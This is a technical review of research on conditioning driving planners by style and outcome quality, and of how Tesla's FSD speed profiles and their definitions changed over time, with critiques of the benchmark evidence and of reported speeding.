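*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, a method that starts from examples of a driving style. Setting reward weights, by contrast, requires a developer to decide in advance which quantities make up the style. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. To find situations where style matters, they examined moments when a human driver had taken over from the automated system, sorted by reasons such as "too conservative". From these situations they built a set of 4,489 clips of aggressive driving.

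The model they adjusted generates many possible paths for a scene, and it had already learned from millions of moments of ordinary driving. For each aggressive clip, it generates eight paths, and each path earns

reward = −½ × average distance from the human's path − ½ × distance from the human's end point

The same kind of group comparison as in Crisp-Drive then makes the closer paths more likely. A second term, with weight b, keeps the model near its original behaviour. The model learns to reproduce where aggressive drivers went. Despite the title, the reward includes no human ratings, and the model does not learn to predict which of two paths people would prefer.

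In a blind comparison on 199 clips, five annotators judged whether the new model's path or the original's was more aggressive in the intended way. The new model was better or equal in 75% of cases. Conventional fine-tuning on the same clips, without reinforcement learning, reached 65%. The measure counts ties as successes, so an unchanged model would score 100%. The 25% of cases in which the annotators preferred the original are more informative. Li and colleagues also chose the clips because the original model did badly on them.

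Path errors are hard to interpret as evidence of style. After fine-tuning, the model's average distance from the human path fell by 25% on aggressive clips, but it also fell by 13% on ordinary ones, where it should have risen if the model had simply become more aggressive. The model's single best path got worse on both kinds of clip. The average probably fell because the model's paths became less varied. When a model stops producing outlying paths, its average error falls, whatever the style.

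The weight b could serve as a scale, since lowering it lets the model move further from its original behaviour. But b acts only during training, so each value needs a separate model. Changing b also has little effect over most of its range. The average error on aggressive clips was 1.49 metres before fine-tuning, 1.18 with b at 0.1, and between 1.12 and 1.13 with b at 0.001 or lower.

Li and colleagues cite a NAVSIM score of 93.95 as evidence that their method preserves safety, but the model that received this score was trained without any Li Auto data, so it had not learned from the aggressive clips. For the aggressive version, they report path errors, variety and the annotators' choices, but not collision figures. In one of their examples, this version moves into the opposite lane, with another vehicle in it, to pass pedestrians or cyclists. The original model would have stayed behind them.

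### Adding part of another planner

In *Composable Driving Style*, Zheng and colleagues make a style scale that works after training. They treat existing planners as teachers, each with its own driving style. Their base planner turns the camera images, speed and route command into a long list of numbers, h0, which a decoder turns into a path.

For each of six teachers, Zheng and colleagues train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the list. If one layer of the network has 2,048 × 2,048 weights, an adapter of the size they use adds about 6% as many. Everything else stays frozen, and training adjusts only the adapter until the decoder produces paths like the teacher's. When the car drives, the network processes each scene with and without the adapter. The difference between the two lists is Δh, and the decoder receives

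h0 + α·Δh

with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose a car is rolling at 5 metres per second and the queue ahead begins to clear. For simplicity, let the list have only two numbers. The base planner produces (0.2, 1.0), and adding the adapter for DiffusionDriveV2, the harshest teacher, changes this to (1.0, 0.6), so Δh is (0.8, −0.4).

- At α = 0 the decoder receives (0.2, 1.0), and the car drives as the base planner would.
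- At α = 0.5 it receives (0.6, 0.8), a list that neither version of the network produced.
- At α = 1 it receives (1.0, 0.6), and the car accelerates much as DiffusionDriveV2 would.

If the car's peak acceleration matched the NAVSIM medians, it would be 0.53 m/s² at the first setting, 1.43 m/s² at the second and 2.66 m/s² at the third. After one second at those rates, the car would be moving at 5.5, 6.4 or 7.7 m/s.

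Δh depends on the scene, whereas StyleDrive's style vector feeds the same numbers into the network in every scene. If the base planner and the teacher would both wait at a red light, the adapter has little to change. But α cannot always produce a halfway path. Zheng and colleagues found that in about 14% of scenes with enough data, the planners' paths fell into two groups along the road, such as going and waiting, and in about 7% they split sideways. The decoder handles this by generating 16 separate paths, each following one option.

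These are the results for DiffusionDriveV2's style on NAVSIM, with H the measure of harshness on which recorded human driving scores 0:

| α | H | PDMS | Peak acceleration (m/s²) | Headway (s) | Time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.912 | 0.53 | 3.76 | 4.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.926 | 0.52 | 3.30 | 3.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.941 | 1.43 | 3.23 | 3.64 |
| 0.75 | 2.78 | 0.947 | 2.55 | 3.01 | 3.35 |
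| 1 | 3.24 | 0.941 | 2.66 | 3.03 | 3.30 |

H rises at every step, but by only 0.06 over the first quarter of the scale and by 1.28 over the third. Zheng and colleagues report that a straight line explains 93% of the variation in H, which is compatible with the setting barely affecting harshness over the first quarter. Most of the fall in headway, by contrast, occurs in that quarter.

Adapters can also be blended. A blend of 60% DiffusionDriveV2 and 40% GTRS, the smoothest of the adapters, achieved the highest PDMS of all, 0.954. The weighted average of the two adapters' H values would be about 2.0, but the blend's H was 2.66, so adding the smoother adapter reduced harshness less than expected. Each blend offered on a menu would therefore need its own measurements.

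### Why harsher driving scored no worse

When α rises from 0 to 0.75, the car accelerates almost five times as hard, yet its PDMS improves by 3.5 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a strong style does not reduce safety, but their results don't support that because several parts of the test mask the downsides of harsher driving.

The decoder's 16 paths go to a selector, which predicts how each would do on a PDMS-like score and picks the best. The prediction assumes that everyone else will continue at their present speed. The system therefore optimises an approximation of the score used to evaluate it. Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 16 raised the PDMS from 0.883 to 0.912, nearly as much as the whole change in style added. A harsh setting may produce more bad paths without lowering the score, as long as one of the 16 is good.

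The selector can also override the style. Suppose that at a gentle setting each of the 16 candidates independently has a 10% chance of taking a tight gap, and that the selector scores going above waiting because it makes more progress. The chance that at least one candidate goes is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The car would therefore take most such gaps even on its gentle setting, though it would accelerate less sharply. TrajHF's NAVSIM result depends on a similar selection step, with 100 candidates per scene.

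NAVSIM also fails to show some drawbacks of aggressive driving, because its replayed traffic never reacts to the car. This cannot be the whole explanation, since StyleDrive's aggressive setting did lose safety points in similar replayed scenes. But Crisp-Drive's aggressive setting did worse partly because it was less good at giving way, which matters most when other vehicles are moving towards the same space.

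Faster driving raises the score directly. The progress subscore rose from 86.7 to 90.5 between α = 0 and α = 0.75, which accounts for roughly 1.6 points of the 3.5-point gain under PDMS's weights. The rest came mainly from fewer collisions and fewer departures from the drivable area, which harsher acceleration is unlikely to have caused. DiffusionDriveV2 on its own stays within the drivable area more often than the base planner, so the adapter may have transferred some of DiffusionDriveV2's competence along with its style. To separate the two effects, researchers would need teachers that are equally competent but differ in harshness.

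PDMS also poorly reflects the changes that the dial makes. Comfort stays at 100.0 when median peak acceleration rises from 0.53 to 2.66 m/s² because the paths remain within the comfort limits. Median time to collision falls by a second, but the time-to-collision subscore rises from 96.3 to 98.1. That subscore depends only on whether a path crosses a fixed threshold, so a car can lose much of its margin in thousands of ordinary scenes without lowering its score.

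PDMS dipped between α = 0.75 and 1 only because progress fell. The collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision subscores all improved slightly over that range, so the dip does not mark the point where harshness becomes dangerous. The 0.75 setting made the most progress, and a developer could not conclude from its PDMS that it was the safest.

A fairer test would run every α with both a randomly chosen candidate and the selector's choice, in a simulation where other road users react. Comparing the two would show how much risk the style adds before the selector filters it out. The simulated reactions would show whether other drivers have to compensate for the risk that remains.

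### Shorter gaps under every style

The study measures harshness and closeness separately, but the dial doesn't control them separately. At full strength, every distilled style leaves a shorter headway than both its own teacher and the base planner, which leaves 3.76 seconds. The study's closeness measure, P, is higher for smaller gaps and 0 for human driving.

| Distilled style | H | P | Teacher's headway (s) | Distilled headway (s) |
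|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS | 0.05 | 2.86 | 4.03 | 2.86 |
| TransFuser | 0.11 | 2.03 | 3.88 | 3.19 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.13 | 2.30 | 3.92 | 3.05 |
| WoTE | 0.17 | 2.00 | 4.18 | 3.16 |
| GoalFlow | 1.97 | 1.93 | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 3.24 | 2.23 | 3.42 | 3.03 |

GTRS is the clearest case. Zheng and colleagues describe its style as cautious, and it does accelerate and brake gently, but its distilled version has the shortest headway of the six, 0.9 seconds shorter than the base planner's. Average speed rose by 8.5%, which explains only part of the difference, because the median distance to the vehicle ahead also fell by 15%, from 12.8 to 10.9 metres. Someone who chose this style because it felt smooth would be following more closely, without any harsh braking to warn them.

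P exaggerates the differences somewhat because it divides by the variation in closeness among the planners, which is small. For GTRS, the distance to the nearest object of any kind fell by only 23 centimetres compared with the base planner. The change in headway is substantial, though, and a driver would probably notice it.

The adapters seem to copy a teacher's acceleration but not its headway. With α at only 0.25, headway had already fallen to between 3.2 and 3.3 seconds for all six styles, so the cause is probably something the adapters share. Any adapter may give the decoder a wider range of paths, from which the selector then picks those that make more progress. The selector alone cannot explain the drop, because the base planner uses it too. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether headway can be controlled independently and say that testing this requires dense traffic that reacts to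 the car. Until someone shows that it can, a developer who wants gentle acceleration and a long headway needs a second control, such as a separately weighted headway term in the reward or a minimum headway enforced outside the network.

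## Asking a policy for good driving

A style label describes how someone drove but not how well. A driver who takes tight gaps with good judgement and one who takes them carelessly can both get the label "aggressive", and a policy trained on that class imitates both. Developers can also tag each recording with its quality, such as a grade from 1 to 5 or a score for how the drive turned out. They train the policy on all the recordings, good and bad, with the tag as an input, and request the best tag when the car drives itself. The policy learns

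p(action | scene, outcome)

Recordings of bad driving are useful here because the policy learns from them which actions go with low scores. The tag records how good a particular drive was, unlike the reward weights that GIGAFLOW and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) give a policy, which define what counts as a good drive.

### Controlling simulated traffic

In *CtRL-Sim*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2024) used this method for the other vehicles in a simulator, so that developers could test a planner among good and bad drivers. They ran recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset through a physics simulator and calculated three returns for each vehicle: its total reward over the rest of the drive for reaching its goal, for avoiding other vehicles and for avoiding the road edge. The model receives the three returns separately, so a developer can ask for a vehicle that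 reaches its goal but is careless around others.

The developer may not know which returns are realistic in a given scene. CtRL-Sim therefore predicts the probability of each return G, multiplies that probability by exp(κG), and samples a return from the reweighted distribution. If the model gives a return of 1 a probability of 80% and a return of 0 a probability of 20%, setting κ = 2 raises the probability of the higher return to 97%, and setting κ = −2 lowers it to 35%.

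Requesting good driving made only a small difference. With κ at 10 for all three returns, the collision rate fell from 5.8% to 5.3%, and the share of vehicles leaving the road fell from 11.8% to 11.0%. Bad driving was also hard to produce at first. The Waymo recordings contain mostly normal driving, so the original model had few examples of low collision returns. Rowe and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 3,500 simulated collision scenarios, and at κ = −25 the fine-tuned model caused 2.1 times as many collisions as the original.

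### Scoring paths that nobody drove

Planners for the car itself face the same shortage. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a driving log holds one path per scene and no quality label. It bends the recorded path into alternatives and scores each in simulation. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 8,192 typical four-second paths and runs all of them through the NAVSIM simulator in every training scene. It then trains a planner to generate paths that match given scores. When the planner drives, it is asked for paths with an overall score between 0.9 and 1.0.

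A simple version of this planner drove too aggressively. The highest-scoring paths often lie just inside a safety limit, and a network that generates continuous paths tends to blur such limits. Requesting a high score therefore made the planner favour progress and cross the limits. FlowR2A reduced the problem by adding the separate subscores as inputs and replacing the single results for time to collision and drivable area with values for each moment of the path. With one path per scene, the time-to-collision subscore rose from 86.9 to 94.9, while progress hardly changed (83.3 to 84.0).

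The exact score can also reveal which path it came from, much as StyleDrive's labels reveal how far the car went. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the planner used scores this way instead of learning what made a path good. Adding a little random noise to the progress and overall scores during training raised the progress subscore from 79.1 to 84.0.

### When a good result was luck

A more basic flaw remains even with unlimited data. Suppose 200 recordings show drivers behind a slow lorry. In 100 of them the driver overtakes through a tight gap. Of these overtakes, 95 score +10 and 5 end in a crash and score −1000. In the other 100 recordings the driver waits, which always scores +8. The average score for overtaking is

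(95 × 10 − 5 × 1000) / 100 = −40.5

The developer requests +10, the best score in the data. Every recording with that score is an overtake, so the policy always overtakes and crashes one time in twenty. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write what such a policy learns as

p(action | scene, score) = p(action | scene) × p(score | scene, action) / p(score | scene)

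For overtaking this is 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.475 = 1, and for waiting it is 0.5 × 0 / 0.475 = 0. The five crashes have no effect on the result because they did not score +10. Two million recordings in the same proportions would give the same policy.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, attribute the failure to selecting recordings by outcome, which distorts the odds the policy learns. The true chance of a crash after pulling out is 5%, but among the recordings that scored +10 it is zero. They prove that a policy trained this way can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if selecting recordings by that outcome doesn't change the odds of what happens after each action. In traffic it often does, because the outcome depends on whether the car ahead brakes or an oncoming car speeds up. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*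 (2025) describes a similar problem in games, where a high return may be due to a weak opponent. On the road, an assertive merge may have scored well because another driver made room.

In the lorry example, requesting +8 could fix the problem, but the developer would first have to work out that +8 is the right target, and the right target changes from scene to scene. In some cases no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two outcomes, success and failure. Suppose a careful manoeuvre succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 100 of 1,000 recordings, while a careless one succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 900. Each accounts for 90 successes, so a policy asked for success chooses each half the time and succeeds half the time, although always choosing the careful manoeuvre would succeed 90% of the time.

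Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the average result can fall short of the requested return:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1 point, α is the share of recordings that reach the requested return, and ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result. With 40 steps, an ε of one in a thousand and an α of 1%, the limit is 163 points, though the whole drive can earn only 40. The guarantee is therefore useless even in a fairly predictable world if few recordings reach the requested return. Requesting a higher return than any recording achieved does not help either. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance rises with the requested return up to about the best return in the data and then drops sharply.

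### The same flaw behind a braking car

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the problem in a simple driving simulation. A car follows another along a straight line for ten seconds. Half the time the leader brakes hard at the last possible moment, and half the time it speeds up. The follower can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 points for a crash. The tests included Decision Transformer, a widely used model that takes the requested return as an input.

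| Method | Average return | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Imitation without a return input | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, return tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Villaflor and colleagues' planner | 78.5 | 100% |

The policy did worse than plain imitation when asked for the highest return, and it crashed every time the car ahead braked. Asking for a lower return worked well, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best value to request quite arbitrary and expected it to be very hard to find in more complex traffic.

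Their more realistic tests in CARLA gave mixed results. On one benchmark, requesting the highest return gave a success rate of 92.0%, compared with 95.3% for imitation, but the rate varied so much between training runs that the difference may be chance. On another, the same request led to 1.7 collisions per kilometre, compared with 4.6 for imitation. In the simple simulation, the outcome depends entirely on luck. In CARLA, more of the difference between good and bad returns probably came from things the car could see or control, and in that case requesting a high return can help.

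Villaflor and colleagues' own planner uses one network to generate the car's possible plans and another to predict how the surroundings might respond. It chooses the plan whose worst predicted outcome is best. In the lorry example, the worst outcome is −1000 for overtaking and +8 for waiting, so the car waits. This method works only if the second network predicts plausible responses. If the predictions include every conceivable accident, almost any movement has a terrible worst case, and if they leave out the oncoming car, overtaking looks safe.

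### Labelling by the expected result

A developer who wants to keep the quality input can label each recording with the average result of its action in that kind of scene, instead of the recording's own result. All 100 overtakes then get −40.5, including the 95 that went well, and all 100 waits get +8, so requesting the best label now makes the car wait.

Paster and colleagues do this without deciding by hand which actions belong together. They train a network to sort recordings into groups. The network has to preserve information about what the agent did, but training penalises any grouping that helps to predict how the surroundings will respond, so a recording's group can't indicate whether the agent was lucky. Each recording is then labelled with its group's average return, and the policy trains on those labels. In a gambling task where one choice always gives 1 point, a policy trained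 on observed returns averaged −0.02, and one trained on the group averages averaged 1.0. In Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, relabelling raised the result from 0.80 to 0.99, where 1 is the best possible. None of the three tasks in the comparison involved driving.

The averages have to be accurate, which is difficult when the worst outcomes are rare. With the scores in the lorry example, overtaking is worth the risk if fewer than about one in 505 attempts ends in a crash. If the true rate were one in 500, waiting would be slightly better, but there would be about an 82% chance that 100 recorded overtakes contained no crash. In that case, their average would be +10, and the relabelled policy would overtake like the original. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 505, a developer would need about 1,500 overtakes without a crash, all similar enough to share a crash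 rate.

Simulation can supply more attempts, but a simulated score may still depend on luck. FlowR2A's simulator replays the traffic from one recording, so a path that closes in on the car ahead may score well because that car happened not to brake. The time-to-collision score catches some of these near misses. To get an expected score, the developer would have to simulate each path against many possible continuations of the traffic, using realistic models of how other drivers react, and average the results.

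### Comparing actions within a scene

Robotics researchers often use a related label, the advantage, which is the expected result of an action minus the expected result in that situation. In the lorry example, the average over both actions is −16.25, so waiting has an advantage of +24.25 and overtaking has an advantage of −24.25. A second network estimates these values from recorded experience. *ROVE* (2026) describes a method that labels each short sequence of actions positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The robot then generates its movements from the difference between what the policy would do under each label.

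*π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) used advantage labels to train robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the amount of work done and roughly halved the failure rate. It also included human corrections, so the gains can't be attributed to the label alone. These robots can repeat a task and fail with little harm, so their expected results are much easier to estimate than the risk of a motorway crash.

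The label can also have little effect on a policy's actions. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that simple versions often produce equally good actions whatever advantage the user requests, especially in long, difficult tasks. Replacing the true advantages with random ones during training hardly changed the direction of the network's weight updates. Even when the label has an effect at first, it may fade. In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026), which used a vision-language model to grade driving in a video game, the requested return clearly changed the car's position in the first curve but had much less effect later on the track.

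### What a grade mixes together

A better average removes luck, but the grade may still reflect the route and traffic as well as the driver's skill and caution. If a developer grades trips by time and incidents, a mediocre driver on an empty road at dawn can score higher than an expert in rush hour. An advantage label removes much of this difference because it compares actions in the same situation, but only as far as the network can recognise that situation. If the data don't record rain or a worn tyre, the label will include its effect as if the driver had caused it.

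Skill and caution are harder to separate. Under the PDMS formula, a car that stands still safely and makes no progress scores 0.58, the same as one that makes full progress but breaches the time-to-collision threshold. Asking a policy for 0.58 therefore doesn't specify which behavior is wanted. Li, Liu and colleagues object to a single score for a similar reason, since the planner can't learn from a zero what went wrong.

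Even asking for a high score can set the driving style. FlowR2A normally keeps the requested safety and comfort scores at their maximum and varies only the overall target score. Under the PDMS formula, a target of 1.0 means full progress, while 0.9 means progress of 0.76, because (5 × 0.76 + 7) / 12 = 0.9. Li, Liu and colleagues found that lower targets give more conservative paths. A passenger who wants a slow, careful ride would therefore have to request a lower score, even though nothing is wrong with driving that way.

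### Separate inputs for skill and style

Driving skill is the ability to make more progress at the same risk, or the same progress at less risk. Style is the choice of how much progress to seek and how much margin to leave. The two can occur in any combination:

| | Cautious style | Assertive style |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Leaves a long gap, spots a queue early and slows smoothly | Sees an adequate gap early, matches speed and merges without making anyone brake |
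| Unskilled | Drives slowly, notices the queue late and brakes hard | Pulls into the same gap without checking the blind spot |

If the policy has only a quality input, it picks up whatever style usually goes with a high grade. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clips are assertive and 40 of those deserve the top grade, while 320 of the 800 cautious clips do. Only 40 of the 360 top-grade clips are assertive, or 11%, compared with 20% of all clips. A request for good driving would make the car more cautious without anybody having chosen that. With a style input alone, "assertive" would mostly mean the other 160 clips, which did not earn the top grade. A policy with both inputs learns

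p(path | scene, style, quality)

and a request for assertive, top-grade driving draws on the 40 clips that fit.

A robot model already has inputs of this kind. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, label each recorded task with its duration, a quality grade from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in each segment. The user can then ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The robot handles objects in places such as kitchens, and speed is only one part of a driving style, but the labels separate how fast the robot worked from how well. Ai and colleagues note that faster recordings often contain fewer mistakes, so a policy trained on such data may still treat a request for speed partly as a request for quality. In driving, faster recordings could contain more mistakes, so developers would have to test each input separately.

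FlowR2A comes close to this separation for a car, because it can hold the safety scores at their maximum while the progress target is raised or lowered. However, Li, Liu and colleagues vary the target to generate a range of candidate paths, and a selector then picks the one with the highest predicted score. To use the target as a style control, a developer would have to stop the selector from overriding the user's choice. The target would also control only progress, not headway or how readily the car changes lane.

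Separate labels also divide the data into smaller groups. StyleDrive has fewer than 120 aggressive lane changes, and if a fifth of them deserved the top grade, the policy would have fewer than 24 examples of good ones. Some combinations of style and grade should have no examples at all. Driving a third of a second behind another car on a motorway, for example, should never earn the top grade, however skilled the driver is. The developer therefore has to set a minimum safety margin for the top grade before training and apply it to every style.

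## Style profiles in cars on sale

Car buyers choose a driving style by name from a menu, and the manufacturer decides how the car drives under each name. Tesla has offered such a menu since 2021 in the system now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Its release notes show how the meanings of the names have changed. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times.

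### From three profiles to five

Tesla released the first profiles on 24 October 2021 with version 10.3 of what was then FSD Beta. Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3 Release Notes* lists the behaviours drivers could control with them: rolling stops, leaving the passing lane, changing lane to gain speed, following distance and "yellow light headway". Tesla did not explain yellow light headway in the notes, but it presumably affects whether the car goes through a light that is about to turn red.

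InsideEVs reported the definitions shown on the car's screen. Chill kept a larger following distance and made fewer lane changes to gain speed. Average kept a medium distance and might roll through stops. Assertive kept a smaller distance, changed lanes more often, stayed in the passing lane and might also roll through stops. In early 2022, Tesla began disabling rolling stops under a recall, which it describes in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*.

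In October 2024, Tesla renamed Average to Standard and Assertive to Hurry in version 12.5.6, as Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6* (2024) reported. Tesla North's *2024.32.30 Release Notes* (2024) gives the new definitions: Chill keeps to slower lanes, Standard drives at normal speed and adjusts to traffic, and Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often. All three definitions had included following distance in 2021, but none of the new ones did.

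Version 14 added a profile at each end of the range in October 2025. Sloth came first, with lower speeds and more conservative lane selection than Chill, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.5*. Mad Max followed on 15 October with version 14.1.2. Teslarati's *Tesla launches ‘Mad Max’ Full Self-Driving Speed Profile, its fastest yet* (2025) quotes Tesla's description of the profile as having higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than Hurry. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had already used the name in 2018 in connection with the company's lorry and in 2019 for a mode of its earlier Autopilot system.

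### What each name promises

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model Y owner's manual, has one line on each profile:

| Profile | What the car does, in Tesla's words |
|---|---|
| Sloth | "drives at or below the speed limit" |
| Chill | "drives in slower lanes and makes minimal lane changes" |
| Standard | "drives at normal speed, and adjusts speed to match the flow of traffic" |
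| Hurry | "drives faster and makes more frequent lane changes" |
| Mad Max | "drives more quickly than in the Hurry profile, with more frequent lane changes" |

The Model S edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* differs slightly, with Sloth driving "under the speed limit". Neither edition gives a number for any profile, and the definitions do not cover how hard the car accelerates, how small a gap it accepts or how closely it follows. Tesla writes elsewhere in the chapter that FSD maintains a following distance, but does not connect this with the profile. A buyer in 2021 could read that Assertive followed more closely than Chill, but the current manual does not show whether Mad Max does too.

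Sloth is the default in both editions. The car saves the driver's last choice with that driver's other settings and uses it on the next trip.

Tesla says the car's speed also depends on navigation data, historical data from other Teslas, the speed of surrounding vehicles and posted limits, but it does not explain how the system weighs these inputs. The same profile could therefore produce different speeds on two roads with the same limit if other Teslas have usually driven faster on one of them. If the historical data include trips driven by FSD, earlier versions of the software may also influence how fast the current one drives.

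Since version 15, which Tesla began releasing on 21 November 2026, the profile has also affected how strictly the car checks that the driver is watching the road. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles" among the changes to driver monitoring, so the cabin camera is more lenient when the car is set to drive faster. Tesla gives no reason in the notes, and the change is hard to reconcile with drivers having less time to react at higher speed.

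### One control instead of two

Before version 14, the driver had separate controls for speed and style. The speed control, Max Speed Offset, set a ceiling as a percentage above the posted limit or the speed that the system predicted for the road:

highest permitted speed = limit × (1 + offset)

With an offset of 10%, the car could reach a maximum of 55 km/h on a 50 km/h road, but the system chose its own speed and could drive more slowly. Drivers could adjust the maximum with the scroll wheel on the steering wheel and change the profile by pushing the scroll wheel left or right.

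In at least one earlier version, the profiles applied only where the speed limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. This was version 12.6.4, which Tesla made for cars with its older HW3 computer, according to Tessie's *Version 2025.2.8.3* (2026). Of the two controls, therefore, only the ceiling had an effect on most town streets.

Version 14 removed the speed ceiling and made the scroll wheel select the profile. According to Tesla's notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.47.6* (2026), "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed," and the driver is responsible for controlling the speed at all times.

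Suppose a driver wants to pass slow lorries promptly but never exceed 110 km/h. With the old controls, they could choose Hurry and set the maximum speed to 110. Now Hurry has its own maximum speed, and switching to Chill to lower it also makes the car overtake less readily. Zheng and colleagues' style dial had a similar problem, since turning up one planner's harshness also shortened the headway.

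Pressing the brake cancels FSD, but Tesla does not list pressing the accelerator among the actions that cancel it. A driver can therefore speed up a little with the system on, but has to select a slower profile or take over to slow down a little. The European version still has a speed offset, though Tesla cut its maximum from 50% to 10% in November 2026, according to Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*.

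Phil Duan, an engineer at Tesla, has defended removing the speed control. Larry Magid's column *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* quotes an October 2024 post in which Duan called set speed a legacy of cruise control. He thinks the user should specify a destination and a driving style, and FSD should find the appropriate speed. After the removal, he wrote that even a maximum speed had proved too complicated.

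Duan's argument works better against cruise control than against a speed ceiling. Cruise control is designed to hold the speed the driver set, even when a lower one would suit the road better. Max Speed Offset set only a maximum, so the system could drive more slowly. A ceiling can get in the way, for example when the car misreads a limit of 100 as 60 and then crawls along a main road. But version 14 still uses posted limits to choose its speed, so even without the ceiling, it can drive too slowly after misreading one.

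### The same name on different roads

In July 2026 Fred Lambert, editor of the news site Electrek, got a speeding ticket with FSD driving in Standard, as he describes in *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026). The system reached 78 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, less than two minutes after he switched it on to show it to two passengers. With the old control he would have capped the speed at 15 km/h over the limit, or 65 km/h. On the highway he was content with Standard, which cruised at 111 km/h.

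Magid had tested four of the five profiles, all but Mad Max, on an earlier release, version 14.1.4. Only Sloth stayed within the speed limit. Chill exceeded it by a couple of miles per hour, and Standard drove past a school at 30 mph when the car's screen showed a limit of 20. Magid had chosen a time when no children were about. Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* includes the site's own January 2026 post about the opposite behavior, with Mad Max driving below the limit while the traffic ahead pulled away.

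| Profile | Limit | Speed | Difference | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 km/h | 78 km/h | +56% | Electrek |
| Standard, school zone | 20 mph | 30 mph | +50% | Magid |
| Standard, freeway | 65 mph | about 70 mph | +8% | Magid |
| Hurry, freeway | 65 mph | 75 mph | +15% | Magid |
| Mad Max | 35 mph | 32 mph | −9% | Teslarati |

These are single observations from different cars and software versions, and people are more likely to report a surprising speed than an ordinary one, so we can't tell from them how the profiles compare on average. Cars set to Standard exceeded the limit by anywhere from 8% to 56%, so the profile's name alone is a poor guide to how far over the limit a car will go. The two largest excesses were on slow roads, where version 12.6.4 would not have applied a profile.

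Owners also complain that the same profile drives differently after an update. When version 14.2.1 came out, Teslarati found that Hurry now seemed to go no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways. The differences between neighbouring profiles had grown, and switching from Mad Max to Hurry made the car brake abruptly. In its notes for version 15, Tesla again mentions improved speed handling for each profile but doesn't describe what changed.

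Some drivers respond by switching profiles to control their speed. In *55 mph setting in a 45 mph zone*, on a forum for Cybertruck owners, Edphonse describes constantly switching profiles on a 1,300-mile trip to stay near the limit. On the freeway, its speed in Chill varied from 8 mph below to 2 mph above the limit the car registered. Edphonse suspected that there were two sets of profiles, one for each type of road. The writer at Teslarati, who uses FSD for more than 72% of his miles, also changes profiles constantly.

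Changes between versions make it harder for a supervising driver to anticipate what the car will do next. A driver who has learned over several months when Hurry changes lane may have to learn it again after an overnight update. As with Kou and colleagues' driving model, version changes also limit how long a test result stays valid, so a measurement of Hurry in one version may be a poor guide to how it behaves in the next.

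The car's dashcam clips now include the speed, the steering angle and whether FSD was on, but Lambert notes that they do not show the profile. He could prove how fast the car went and that he was not pressing the accelerator, but readers had to take his word that the car was in Standard.

### Learning from corrections

Tesla's answer to these complaints is that the car should work out what the driver wants. On 3 August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI software, wrote in a post on X, reproduced in full by Teslarati, that "Max speed control is an anti pattern." In software engineering, an anti-pattern is a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves. He added that Tesla was working to better learn the user's implied preferences. According to EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*, Elluswamy was replying to a well-known tester who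 hoped the control would never return.

Two weeks earlier, Musk had posted that a coming release would remember individual preferences, but he gave no version or date (BASENOR, *Tesla FSD Will Soon Remember Your Preferences*, 2026). The notes for version 15 describe two such features. The car now uses the owner's parking history to choose a parking space. It can also slow down for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or raising the profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows down there.

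The camera feature follows a simple rule, and the owner can view and delete saved cameras. Learning a preferred speed is much harder, because the system has to infer why the driver intervened and where else the driver would want the same change. A driver who brakes at 70 km/h may find 70 too fast, or may have seen a child near the kerb or a police car. TrajHF also required sorting driver takeovers by reason.

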